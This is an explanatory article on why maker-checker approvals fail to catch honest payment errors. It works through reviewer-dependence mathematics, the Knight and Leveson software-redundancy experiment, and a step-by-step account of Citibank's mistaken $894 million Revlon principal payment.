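# Why maker-checker and four-eyes approvals fail to stop large erroneous payments

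## What maker-checker approval is and what it is meant to do

Maker-checker is a rule that one person enters a transaction and a different person must approve it before it takes effect. Banks apply it to payments, changes to customers' details and the settings that control what each employee may do. Many bankers call it the four-eyes principle because two people have to look, and some banks require six eyes, meaning three people, for a large payment. The rule is meant to stop a dishonest employee acting alone from diverting the bank's money, and to give the bank a chance to catch an honest error before the money leaves.

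Several of the largest mistaken payments on record were honest errors that every reviewer approved, including the roughly $900 million that Citibank accidentally sent to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon in August 2020. An erroneous payment is one that the institution authorised but did not intend, whether in its amount, recipient, unit or kind (for example, a repayment of principal when only interest was due).

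### The path of one payment

Suppose a company is buying a warehouse and wants its bank in New York to send $48 million to the seller.

The payment starts as an instruction, which the company's treasurer might give through the bank's website, by telephone or in a signed letter. Two people at the company may already have handled it, because banks also offer maker-checker to their customers. Citi's *Dual Approval Fraud Article*, a guide for business clients from Citibank's parent company, mentions up to nine levels of approval. A bank employee, working from the customer's own words, then establishes that the instruction is genuine, often by calling back a person the company has named in advance. Other payments begin inside the bank as internal requests. For example, a department that administers a loan may ask for interest to be sent to the lenders.

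Next, the maker reads the instruction and types the amount, currency, recipient, account number and date into the bank's payment software. Only the maker starts with an empty form, so the maker must decide how to enter the request using the software's fields and options.

The checker opens the finished entry at another terminal and is supposed to verify that it is accurate and that someone with the authority to order the payment did order it. This requires checking the original instruction as well as the screen. For a payment of this size, a third person, the approver, may have to give the final release. The approver generally sees the same entry, now with two colleagues' names attached, and any supporting documents the bank's procedure requires.

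After the approver clicks, the software composes a payment message and sends it to the payment network, with no person involved at this stage. The software may block the message if the payment breaks a rule the bank has programmed in advance, but otherwise the payment goes out. FDIC's *Wire Transfers* (2025), a module for examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank supervisor, has them consider limits on the amounts staff may enter or approve, on the time of day and on the recipient's country.

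Settlement, the actual movement of money between the banks, would probably take place on Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's transfer system. The Federal Reserve debits the sending bank's account and credits the receiving bank's. A single payment can be as large as $999,999,999.99. Settlement on Fedwire is "immediate, final, and irrevocable", in the words of the FDIC module, so a bank that spots its error even a minute later cannot cancel the payment and has to ask for the money back.

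Reconciliation comes last. An employee compares the money that actually moved with the money the bank expected to move, usually after the payment has gone. The FDIC wants examiners to look for independent data at this step, such as records or logs from a system other than the one that made the payment. This is because, if the bank has sent $480 million instead of $48 million, the payment system's own report will list a properly authorised payment of $480 million. Whoever does the reconciliation is the first to look at where the money went, since the maker, the checker and the approver all looked at a description of a payment that had not happened yet.

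### Counting the eyes

The law firm Cadwalader described Citibank's six-eye procedure in a 2021 memo on the Revlon payment. The maker enters the payment information, the checker reviews and verifies the transaction, and the approver conducts "a final check on the maker and checker's work".

The number of eyes includes the maker's, so four-eyes approval involves one review and six-eye approval involves two. An approver can check colleagues' work without redoing it from the customer's instruction, and a procedure may not specify whether the approver should go back to that instruction.

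Banks build the maker and checker roles into their software. Oracle's *Maker – Checker*, a documentation page for a payments product, describes a system in which every operation needs authorisation from another user "with the requisite rights". Software can reliably enforce this rule by checking that a user other than the maker clicked the approval button, but it cannot check whether that user read the screen.

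### A control designed against theft

Maker-checker comes from the separation of duties, a broader practice of dividing a task so that no one person controls all of it. For example, the employee who adds new suppliers to a company's books does not also pay them, and the employee who holds the cash does not also record how much there should be.

For banks, the international text on the subject comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree on standards. The Committee still lists its *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* (1998) as current. Its principles for operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people and systems, date from 2003 and were updated for the second time in *Revisions to the principles for the sound management of operational risk* (2021). In the wording now in force, *Operational risk*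 (2026), the Committee says that an effective control environment "requires appropriate segregation of duties". It defines dual controls as processes in which two or more separate entities, usually persons, operate "in concert" to protect sensitive functions or information. Where a person or team has conflicting duties without dual controls or another countermeasure, it warns of "concealment of losses, errors or other inappropriate actions".

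That warning does mention errors, but the Basel Committee's fear in this passage is that somebody will hide them, and a rule against hiding errors is mainly about honesty. People can also operate in concert without checking anything independently, as when two officers turn two keys to open a vault and neither examines the other's key. The Committee does not rely on separation of duties alone. It lists approval processes, monitoring of risk limits and regular reconciliation as further controls that a bank should have as appropriate, along with a policy that keeps employees away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks. Such absences are a traditional way of exposing hidden fraud, because a colleague takes over the desk.

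The FDIC module states the purpose more directly. It has examiners consider whether the bank separates the duties of establishing access rights, originating payment orders and approving them, along with any other combination of duties that could pose a risk of "fraud or other malfeasance". Similarly, Citi highly recommends that its clients use dual approval for online payments, but requires it for changes to user profiles and entitlements, where an inside thief might well want to start.

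Maker-checker approval can deter fraud even if it is poor at detecting errors, because a thief has to consider the checker beforehand. The thief must either recruit the checker, which creates a second person who might talk, or gamble that the checker will not notice. Even if the checker notices only one bad payment in five, a 20 percent chance of dismissal and prosecution may be enough to deter an employee. The control would then have worked without the checker catching anything.

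The same checker cannot deter honest errors, because a maker who has typed an extra zero does not know it is there. The error is stopped only if the checker notices it, and this checker misses four out of five. A thief needs a dishonest checker or some luck, whereas an extra zero can get past an honest checker who is a little tired.

Banks may still be right to expect the second person to catch some errors. They commonly tell that person to check that a payment is accurate as well as authorized, and Citi tells its clients that dual approval also protects against "unintended errors". But even if the rule has prevented theft, that is poor evidence of how well it prevents errors.

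### Slips and mistakes

A reviewer's chance of catching an honest error depends a good deal on whether it is a slip or a mistake. In a slip, a person intends the right action but does something else, such as mistyping a digit. The psychologist Donald Norman defines slips in much the same way in his article *Design rules based on analyses of human error*. A mistake happens when someone does what they intended, but the intention rests on a wrong belief. According to a review of definitions in *What do family physicians consider an error?*, the psychologist James Reason defined a mistake as using a wrong plan to achieve an aim, and linked slips to failures of attention.

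*Reducing number entry errors*, a 2010 paper on how people key numbers into machines, distinguishes between mistakes, slips and violations, using an expenses spreadsheet as an example. Someone who picks up the wrong receipts and copies them accurately makes a mistake, while someone who has the right receipts but hits the wrong key makes a slip. Inflating the claim on purpose is a violation, which belongs with fraud.

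In the warehouse payment, a maker who means to type 48,000,000 but types 480,000,000 has made a slip. It would be a mistake if a Japanese firm ordered a payment of 48,000,000 yen and the maker entered $48,000,000, believing that the form gave amounts in dollars. The payment would be more than a hundred times too large, even though every digit matched the form.

A checker who compares the instruction with the screen has a fair chance of finding the extra zero, because the two numbers differ. In the yen case the numbers match, so a checker who also assumes the form is in dollars will not find the error, however long they look.

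### The argument for a second signature

Citi's argument for maker-checker approval is that "sooner or later everybody will make a mistake", however clever, trusted or trained they are, and that the process adds "a second pair of eyes".

This is sensible as far as it goes, but as an argument it has a gap. If everybody makes mistakes sooner or later, so does the checker. For a second signature to bring the risk down a long way, the checker has to be right on the particular occasions when the maker was wrong, and the mere fact that there are two of them does not guarantee it. Filling the gap takes five premises:

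1. Reviewers miss different errors.
2. The screen shows what the system will do.
3. Each reviewer does the work afresh.
4. Each reviewer compares the thing that can be wrong.
5. Attention holds up when errors are rare.

A reviewer's miss rate is the share of real errors that the reviewer approves. If the argument is sound, the joint miss rate, the share that all reviewers approve, is very low.

Multiplying reviewers' miss rates gives the chance that an error gets past all of them only if an error that gets past one reviewer is no likelier than any other to get past the next. Colleagues from the same team, with the same training and the same idea of what a form means, may well miss the same errors, so the tiny number that the multiplication produces may be too low.

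The premise that the screen shows what the system will do concerns software more than people. Reviewers approve what they see on the screen, but the system follows its settings, and the two can differ. The Basel Committee notes that automated processes are less prone to error than manual ones but introduce risks that a bank must address. If the screen omits the account the money will come from, or if staff misunderstand one of its labels, careful reviewers can approve a payment that none of them would have wanted.

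Whether reviewers do the work afresh depends on how people behave when they know that others are involved. A checker may read less closely if they trust the maker or expect the approver to find anything serious. The approver has similar reasons to relax, since two names are already on the entry.

The yen payment shows why it matters what the checker compares. The error was in the unit, so even a diligent, alert checker who was not influenced by the maker would approve the payment after comparing only the digits.

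The check also depends on the checker's attention. Almost every payment a checker sees is correct, so the checker is looking for errors that rarely appear. *Reducing number entry errors* reports that the more skilled users are, the less attention they pay to outcomes that should be routine, and the more likely number entry errors are to go unnoticed. This should worry a bank that reserves its largest payments for its most experienced staff. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), cautions people who assess risks against assuming that an operator will always be present, detect a problem and act on it at once. It also cautions them against relying on training to deal with slips. A bank that relies on a trained checker to catch slips is making both assumptions.

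The five premises overlap. A misleading screen can make reviewers miss the same errors, so when the screen is wrong, the premise that they miss different errors tends to fail too. The premises are still worth separating because their remedies differ. A checker from another department might help if one team shares a mistaken belief, but would not fix a screen that leaves out the account.

The conclusion needs all five premises if the joint miss rate is to be very low across the errors that actually occur. If the screen hides an error, reviewers can't see it, however independent and attentive they are. If they compare the wrong thing, they will all get the same wrong answer, even if each makes a fresh comparison. A bank that claims only that a second person will catch some errors, chiefly typing slips that show up against the instruction, can be right even when the premises are far from fully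 met. But the bank needs the stronger claim for large Fedwire payments, which can run to almost a billion dollars and settle irrevocably.

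## How much a second reviewer adds when reviewers make the same mistakes

Suppose a bank's checkers miss one error in ten, and its approvers would also miss one in ten if they reviewed the same errors on their own. The share of errors that gets past both is one in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1) only if their misses are independent, meaning that an approver is no more likely to miss an error the checkers missed than one the checkers caught.

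The rule that holds in every case is slightly longer:

chance that both miss = chance that the checker misses × chance that the approver misses an error the checker has missed

The bank can't infer from an approver's overall record how many of the checker's missed errors the approver will catch. If the checker misses 10 percent of errors, an approver who catches 90 percent of all errors might also catch 90 percent of those, in which case 1 percent of errors go through. But the same approver might catch none of them, because the errors the checker misses are the ones the approver also misses. Then 10 percent go through, and the approver adds no protection against honest errors.

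### Estimating the dependence between two people

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants face the same problem when they estimate the chance that one operator leaves a valve in the wrong position and a colleague fails to notice. They still use formulas from the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*, a report that the psychologists Swain and Guttmann published for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1980.

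Swain and Guttmann consider Person A doing a task and Person B, who is about as accurate, checking it. If B's performance is independent of A's, the chance that an error survives is A's error rate squared, but they call such independence "most unusual". Under complete dependence, B always fails when A does. They define three levels between these extremes and give each level a formula for the chance that one person fails when the person before has failed. The formulas apply to any two consecutive tasks, so they can also describe an approver who follows a checker. In the table, k is the approver's basic miss rate, which is how often the approver would miss errors if there were no dependence.

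| Dependence | Formula | Approver's miss rate after the checker has missed, if k = 0.1 | Errors both miss, if the checker also misses 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.1 | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.145 | 1.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.229 | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.55 | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 10% |

All five are versions of a single formula, as Yang and Park show in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (2026):

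approver's miss rate after the checker has missed = d + (1 − d) × k

Here d is the degree of dependence, which is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. It can be thought of as the fraction of the checker's misses that the approver automatically repeats. In the remaining cases, the approver has the usual chance k of missing the error.

A bank therefore cannot solve this problem just by finding a very careful approver. At high dependence, an approver who misses only one error in a thousand when working alone will still miss about half of the errors that the checker missed. When k is small, nearly all of the approver's miss rate comes from d.

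The analyst has to judge which level of dependence applies. Swain and Guttmann advise assuming more dependence between people who are similar in status, training and responsibility, and between tasks that are close together in time and place. An analyst who can't decide between two levels should choose the higher one. A checker and an approver from the same team who look at the same payment within the same hour meet most of the conditions for higher dependence.

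The kind of error matters too, because a fresh look is much better at finding slips than errors of interpretation. Swain and Guttmann give the example of someone filling in a tax return. If this person adds up a column of figures twice in a row in the same direction, the dependence between the two attempts is high. Adding in the other direction the second time makes it low, and waiting a day, until the person has forgotten the sums, brings it close to zero. But if an instruction on the form is ambiguous, the person will probably read it the same way the next day, so Swain and Guttmann would assume high or complete dependence for errors of interpretation.

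These numbers rest more on judgement than on measurement. Swain and Guttmann put low, moderate and high dependence at roughly 5, 15 and 50 percent of the way from the basic rate to certain failure, and called these "interim values". An earlier version had spaced the levels evenly, with low dependence a quarter of the way along. They dropped that spacing because the step from zero to low dependence looked much too large. For two tasks with error rates of 1 percent each, it multiplied the chance of failing both by 25. They chose the new values because they gave believable answers, said so openly, and hoped others would verify what they called their speculations.

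According to Yang and Park, analysts have used the formulas unmodified for over four decades. Yang and Park tried to measure d using student operators on a nuclear plant simulator and got estimates from about 20 to 100 percent. But each estimate rests on only one or two double failures in 12 to 16 trials, and the data concern consecutive actions by the same operator, so they are weak evidence about one person reviewing another. The NRC has since developed a model of how a first failure changes the context of later actions. For a bank, the table is most useful as a warning that the value of a second reviewer depends heavily on d, which nobody has measured well. If two reviewers each miss one error in ten, anywhere from 1 to 10 percent of errors could get through.

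### Why reviewers who never meet miss the same errors

The formulas don't specify where the dependence comes from. One source is contact, since an approver who sees a colleague's name on the entry may put in less effort. But a bank can't eliminate dependence just by keeping its reviewers apart. Some errors are harder to see than others, so even reviewers who have never met will tend to miss the same ones.

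The proof comes from research on N-version programming, a software engineering method in which several people or teams separately write programs to the same specification, a computer runs them all, and the majority answer wins. The cost of writing several versions long confined the method mostly to safety-critical systems, although Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again because language models produce code cheaply. The method relies on separate authors making different mistakes. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a NASA memorandum, works out the conditions under which the programs would fail independently. Its model concerns programs that fail on certain inputs, but the same mathematics applies to reviewers who miss certain errors.

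The difficulty of an error x, written θ(x), is the chance that a reviewer picked at random from the bank's staff will miss it. For an extra zero on the screen, θ might be 0.05. For a misunderstanding that most of the staff share, it might be 0.9. If two reviewers are picked at random and work separately, the chance that both miss x is θ(x) × θ(x), because nothing connects them except the error itself.

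The bank doesn't know in advance which error it will face, so it has to average over all the errors that occur. Writing E for that average:

P(one reviewer misses) = E[θ]

P(both reviewers miss) = E[θ²]

The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging this gives Eckhardt and Lee's result:

P(both reviewers miss) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

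Multiplying the miss rates gives only (E[θ])² and leaves out Var(θ), the variance in difficulty across errors. For reviewers drawn from the same pool, multiplication is therefore correct only if every error is equally hard to see. Otherwise the variance is positive, and multiplication overstates how much the second review helps.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Each comes up tails 40 percent of the time under one condition and 60 percent under another, and somebody chooses the condition at random before tossing both. Each coin comes up tails half the time overall, so multiplying their individual chances gives a 0.25 chance of two tails. The true chance is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, even though neither coin affects the other.

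The discrepancy is small here because 40 and 60 percent are not far apart, but it can be huge even when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee considered one hypothetical population of programs in which the average program failed on two inputs in 10,000. Taking a majority vote among five of these programs cut the failure rate about a hundredfold. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have cut it more than a hundred-thousandfold.

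### An example with easy and hard errors

Suppose 95 percent of a bank's payment errors are easy to see, and any reviewer misses them 5 percent of the time. The other 5 percent are hard to see, and any reviewer misses them 95 percent of the time. One reviewer then misses 9.5 percent of all errors (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095).

The chance that two reviewers both miss an error is 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475, or about 4.8 percent. Eckhardt and Lee's formula gives the same answer by adding the square of the mean miss rate (0.0090) to the variance (0.0385). With three reviewers, the chance that all miss it is about 4.3 percent. If misses were independent, the figures would be 0.9 percent for two reviewers and 0.09 percent for three.

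The reason is easier to see by following 10,000 errors through the process:

| Reviewers so far | Easy errors left | Hard errors left | All errors left | All errors left if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| One | 475 | 475 | 950 | 950 |
| Two | 24 | 451 | 475 | 90 |
| Three | 1 | 429 | 430 | 9 |

The first reviewer stops more than nine errors in ten. The third is just as good at catching errors, but stops fewer than one in ten of those that reach them, because 95 percent of those are hard to catch. Ten reviewers would still let through about 300 of the original 10,000 errors.

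Swain and Guttmann's formulas do not capture this decline because, for simplicity, they make each person's performance depend only on that of the person immediately before. In the example, the chance that a reviewer misses an error everyone before them missed rises from 50 percent for the second reviewer to about 90 percent for the third.

The numbers in this example are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If reviewers missed the hard errors only half of the time, two reviewers would let through about 1.5 percent of all errors and three about 0.6 percent, so a third reviewer would be worth having. The value of another reviewer therefore depends largely on whether a bank's most dangerous errors are hard to see or almost impossible to see. Citibank's maker, checker and approver all let the Revlon payment through, as one would expect of an error that is almost impossible to see.

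### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), the computer scientists Knight and Leveson ran a large test of whether difficulty varies enough to matter in practice. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simple anti-missile system that would read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

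Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program so that a common set would not filter out shared faults. They then ran all 27 programs on one million new cases and compared the answers with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the others were right in more than 99 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and in two of those cases eight failed at once. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 joint failures. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

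About half of the faults involved more than one program. Working at separate universities did not prevent shared faults, since in the preliminary analysis every one of them appeared at both. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in theory but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, overlooked one of the two ways the points can be arranged. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and all 37 cases were among the 231. Using the first program to check the second would have caught none of those 37 errors.

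Advocates of N-version programming criticized the experiment, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quote and answer them at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics complained, among other things, that students had written the programs as coursework, without proper development standards, and that 200 test cases were far too few. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had done their own testing beforehand, and that the average program failed in only 0.07 percent of cases, a lower failure rate than any the critics had published for their own experiments.

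The critics also cited a UCLA study in which programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical. But independence concerns whether programs fail on the same input, and Knight and Leveson had found that seemingly unrelated faults could still make programs fail together. As far as they could tell from the published papers, nobody had tested the UCLA programs for independence.

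Joseph objected that programs failing on the same input may give different wrong answers, in which case the vote does not produce a wrong result. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer when it needs one has still failed. The objection has little force for bank approvals, because reviewers who miss an error all approve the payment.

The complaint about scale is harder to dismiss. The specification was six pages long, and one student needed only 327 lines of code. Knight and Leveson pointed out that the UCLA programs were also small by industrial standards, but that doesn't make their own result more general, and they had warned that it might not extend to other programs. However, according to their reply, a NASA-led group that included Kelly reached the same conclusion with 20 programs. Lyu was still not satisfied years later. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability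 Features of N-Version Programming*, by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, called the correlation of faults a "debatable topic".

Redundancy still helped in Knight and Leveson's data. A majority vote among three programs failed in about 0.004 percent of cases, roughly one-eighteenth the rate of the average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed in about one case in a million, a rate more than thirty times lower still.

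The students were more separated than a payment approver is, since they never saw one another's work and some were 3,000 miles apart. They still failed together far more often than chance would predict, so a bank needs a good reason to assume that its own reviewers don't. Reviewing a payment is a different task from writing a program, though, so there is no reason to expect the same tenfold excess of joint failures in a bank.

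### Whether more reviewers always help

To explain why so many of the surviving faults were shared, Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and testing may tend to catch one-off faults and leave the "typical human misconceptions" that ordinary checks do not easily detect. Something similar probably happens with payments. The maker may notice a mistyped digit at once, and if not, a checker with the instruction to hand may catch it. By the time a third person sees the payment, most such slips have been corrected, and a large share of the remaining errors are ones that made sense to everyone who looked.

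Better training does not necessarily stop reviewers from making the same mistakes. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs less diverse. Similarly, a bank that trains all its reviewers on the same list of past errors may improve each reviewer but leave them with the same blind spots.

Adding a reviewer can't make an error more likely to get through, provided the others work exactly as before, because an error gets through only if every reviewer misses it. This wouldn't always be true if banks approved payments by majority vote. Eckhardt and Lee show that if 60 percent of programmers would get certain inputs wrong, adding more programs to a majority-vote system makes it less reliable. In the example, even the third reviewer stops 45 errors, and if one of them is a $900 million payment,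 stopping it justifies that reviewer's salary.

Adding a third reviewer may change how the other two work. Even if it doesn't, a bank that multiplies miss rates will believe that three reviewers together miss 9 errors in 10,000 when they actually miss 430. It might then raise its payment limits or drop some other check that it still needs. It also has to consider how else it could use the third reviewer's time.

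One alternative is to use a different kind of reviewer. Eckhardt and Lee's formula assumes that reviewers come from a single pool and, on average, find the same errors hard. Individuals can still differ, and Eckhardt and Lee note that two programs may even fail on entirely separate inputs. One person's failure can also make the next person's less likely, which is called negative dependence. Swain and Guttmann mention rivalry between workers as a possible cause, but they leave negative dependence out of their formulas because they think it is rare in plants where people cooperate. Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, consider both negative dependence and the usual positive kind.

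Suppose the bank replaces the second reviewer in the example with someone from another department, who misses 20 percent of the easy errors but only half of the hard ones. Working alone, this person would miss 21.5 percent of all errors, more than twice as many as the usual reviewer, so a bank that chose approvers by individual accuracy would reject them. But if they checked payments after the usual first reviewer, they would let through 95 easy errors and about 238 hard ones, or 333 in total, compared with 475 for two of the usual reviewers and 430 for three.

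## When all reviewers misread the same screen

On 11 August 2020, a payment error got past three reviewers at Citibank. The bank meant to send Revlon's lenders about $7.8 million in interest, but also sent them $894 million of principal. All three reviewers had the right payment in mind but misunderstood the screen they were using to make it.

Judge Jesse Furman held a trial in New York that December and established what had happened. The Second Circuit's *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), the appeals court opinion that reversed his ruling on who could keep the money, repeats his factual findings almost word for word.

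### Why Citibank entered a repayment that nobody was making

Revlon borrowed $1.8 billion in 2016 from a large group of lenders and did not have to repay it until September 2023. As the loan's administrative agent, Citibank collected Revlon's payments and passed them on to the lenders.

In August 2020, five of the lenders were exchanging their share of this loan for a share of a newer one. In such an exchange, the borrower pays the accumulated interest in cash but replaces the principal with new debt. Revlon owed interest that day only to those five lenders, but it decided to pay interest to every lender because this was administratively easier. Cadwalader attributes the decision to technical limitations in Citibank's back-office systems.

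The bank handled the loan in Flexcube, a program that Banking Dive dates to the 1990s. The easiest, and perhaps only, way to carry out the exchange was to enter the whole loan as if Revlon had paid it off. The program would then pay the accrued interest to every lender, and staff could set the loan up again with the remaining lenders and a slightly smaller balance.

But entering a full repayment also creates a principal payment, in this case of $894 million. Citibank had an internal account, called a wash account, for bookkeeping entries that involved no cash. If staff directed the principal there, the books would show the old loan as repaid and no principal would leave the bank.

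Flexcube sent every payment out as a wire unless an employee overrode that default, because most of the payments Citibank made with it went to outside parties. The default saves work when a bank is sending hundreds of ordinary wires a day. For the Revlon loan, it meant that the principal would go to the lenders if an employee filled in the override incompletely.

### From entry to release in about an hour

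Asia Insurance Post reported from the trial that the team that handled the payment had six Citibank employees in Delaware and nine employees of the technology company Wipro in India. Vincent Fratta, the approver, had managed the team since 2012. The maker, Santhosh Kuppusamy Ravi, and the checker, Arokia Raj, were Wipro employees who worked only on Citibank matters.

At about 4 p.m. the team learned that the exchange would close that day or the next, and that the principal should go to the wash account. Revlon's interest money arrived at 4:54 p.m., and Ravi built the transaction between 5:15 and 5:45.

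The screen gave Ravi several boxes to tick, each with a space for an account number. Citibank's manual gave this instruction for keeping principal in the bank: "ALL of the below field[s] must be set to the wash account", followed by FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL. Ravi ticked PRINCIPAL and entered the wash account there, but left FRONT and FUND unticked. He, Raj and Fratta all believed this was enough.

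Their belief is easy to understand. Lowenstein Sandler's *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan*, a law firm's commentary on the case, notes that the user "clearly directs" the principal to an internal account and tells the system to overwrite its default instruction. The commentary calls the other two fields, FRONT and FUND, "cryptic additions". Someone who wants to redirect principal and finds a field labelled PRINCIPAL has little reason to look for two more.

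At 5:45 Ravi emailed Raj for approval, saying that the transaction would send principal to the wash account and interest to the lenders' accounts. Raj reviewed the entry, agreed, and wrote to Fratta that the principal was "set to Wash". Fratta replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash." All three described the payment that the team wanted and assumed that the entry would produce it.

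Raj then carried out the final steps, and Flexcube displayed a warning known as a stop sign: "Account used is Wire Account and Funds will be sent out of the bank." He had to choose whether to continue. The warning did not show the amount or whether the funds were interest, principal or both. Raj expected to send interest out of the bank, so he clicked yes.

Shortly after 6 p.m. he told the team that the interest had gone to investors and the principal to Citibank's own wash account. Ravi gathered the supporting records, as the standard procedure required, and sent them to Raj at 6:53. The records included screenshots that listed $7.8 million in interest and $894 million in principal under the heading "Amount Paid". Ravi thought the principal had been paid to the wash account, so he took the screenshots as confirmation.

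### How the bank found the error

Raj discovered the error himself. He began his usual reconciliation at about 9 a.m. the next day, quickly found surprisingly large discrepancies, and realized that the principal had gone to the lenders.

At 9:37 he told Fratta that the principal had been set to go to the wash account but the money seemed to have left anyway, and asked whether to report this to the technology staff. Fratta said it could be a "tech issue". At 10:26 he sent the support group screenshots and wrote that they showed the wash account and the boxes "checked appropriately". He also warned his own team that Flexcube was not working properly and would send their payments out of the bank. Ravi reported the same problem to technical support at 10:46.

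Flexcube had behaved as the manual indicated it would. Fratta learned during the day that the two missing fields had caused the error, and at 1:53 p.m. he told colleagues that a processing error had sent $893,944,008.52 to 315 lenders. In his court declaration, reported by Banking Dive, he said he came to accept that there had been no glitch and that "I was one of the humans responsible for the error".

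By mid-morning, Fratta and Ravi knew that almost $900 million had gone to the wrong place. They had every reason to examine the entry closely, but they still thought it was right and spent hours blaming the software. This suggests that inattention alone does not explain why the three missed the error the evening before.

### Why the entry looked correct

Vincent Farrell, the head of Citibank's North American loan operations, told the court that this was a processing error and not a "fat-finger mistake", the usual term for pressing the wrong key. It was a mistake rather than a slip, because Ravi made the entry he intended but misunderstood what it would do. Reviewers had no stray digit to find in the amounts, because each lender received exactly the principal and interest outstanding on its share of the loan.

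A reviewer checks a screen by comparing it with what he thinks a correct screen looks like. Raj thought a correct screen would have the wash account in the PRINCIPAL field, and this one did. Ravi had made the wrong entry because he believed the same thing. A reviewer who shares the maker's mistaken belief about what a screen means will think the wrong entry is correct, however carefully he looks.

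The table compares what the team saw with what it would have seen if the principal had been staying in the bank.

| What the team could look at | If the principal had stayed in the bank | What the team saw |
|---|---|---|
| PRINCIPAL field | Wash account | Wash account |
| FRONT and FUND fields | Wash account | Not selected |
| Colleagues' emails | Principal going to wash | Principal going to wash |
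| Warning before release | Funds will leave the bank | Funds will leave the bank |
| Record of money moved, the next morning | About $7.8 million out | About $902 million out |

The warning was true of both payments, as BTW Media points out in an analysis of the case, so it could not help Raj to tell them apart. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this precise:

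odds of an error after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the payment is wrong ÷ chance of the warning if the payment is right)

If the warning appears whenever money is about to leave the bank, as its wording suggests, it is certain to appear whether the payment is right or wrong, so seeing it does not change the odds. A checker who thought beforehand that one such payment in 10,000 was wrong should think the same afterwards. Even someone reading the warning for the first time, with full attention, would have learned nothing about whether the payment was right, so the problem is not that people grow used to warnings and click through them. If the warning had included the amount, $902 million, the chance of seeing it on a correct payment would have been close to zero.

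The unticked FRONT and FUND boxes, by contrast, were visible on the screen, but a reviewer would recognize the error only if they knew the boxes should be ticked. To anyone else, an unticked box looks like an option that doesn't apply.

A confusing interface can mislead people in similar ways even if they have never worked together. *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026) reports an experiment with 22 errors in 518 tasks. One participant mistook the Nuclear Island System for the Nuclear Island Auxiliary System, which the study attributes to overlapping names and an interface that did too little to distinguish them. The study matches this error to a past event in which someone confused two other systems, RIS and RCV. One match does not show how often such errors recur, but it suggests that replacing the person may leave the cause in place.

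Another participant in the same experiment also confused two systems, but caught the error when checking a second time. A second check can work when people know the right answer but have misread the screen. Fratta's second check on the morning of 12 August failed because he had read the screen accurately but misunderstood what it meant.

### Changing the reviewer, or what the reviewer sees

Even if Raj had spent the whole evening on the entry, confirming every digit of the wash account number and checking that he had the right loan, he would still have passed over FRONT and FUND because he thought they were irrelevant. More diligence would have helped only if it had led him to look up the rule. That was unlikely because, as the usability specialist Komischke explains in *Bad UX Cost Citibank $500M* (2021), the staff thought they were doing the right thing and had no reason to consult any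 help.

The bank could instead have asked a second person to re-enter the transaction in an empty form, without seeing Ravi's entry or his email, and then compared the two versions. This blind check is good at exposing slips, since two people are unlikely to mistype the same digit. But if the second person also believed that PRINCIPAL was enough, both entries would omit the same two fields and match. The match would probably make the bank more confident in a payment that was still wrong.

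How often blind re-entry would catch the error depends on the share of staff who held the belief, which in Eckhardt and Lee's terms is the error's difficulty, θ. Suppose 12 people in a team of 15 held the belief, including the maker. Of the 14 others who might do the re-entry, 11 would repeat the error, so the check would miss it 79 percent of the time (11/14).

Nobody seems to have surveyed Fratta's team, but all three reviewers were wrong, which is some evidence that the belief was common. If only 7 people in a team of 15 held it, three people picked at random would all hold it about 8 percent of the time. If 12 held it, the figure would be 48 percent. The evidence is weaker because the bank did not pick its reviewers at random. They worked together and may have learned the belief from one another, in which case the rest of the team might not have shared it.

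A reviewer who never saw Flexcube's fields could compare the instruction to pay interest with a list of the amounts about to leave the bank and their recipients. They would not need to know what FRONT and FUND meant to notice that the payments were $894 million too high.

Raj came close to being this reviewer. He approved the payment at about 6 p.m. and spotted the error some fifteen hours later, while still believing that he had set the transaction up correctly. He knew no more about Flexcube than he had the evening before, but he was now looking at a record of where the money had gone.

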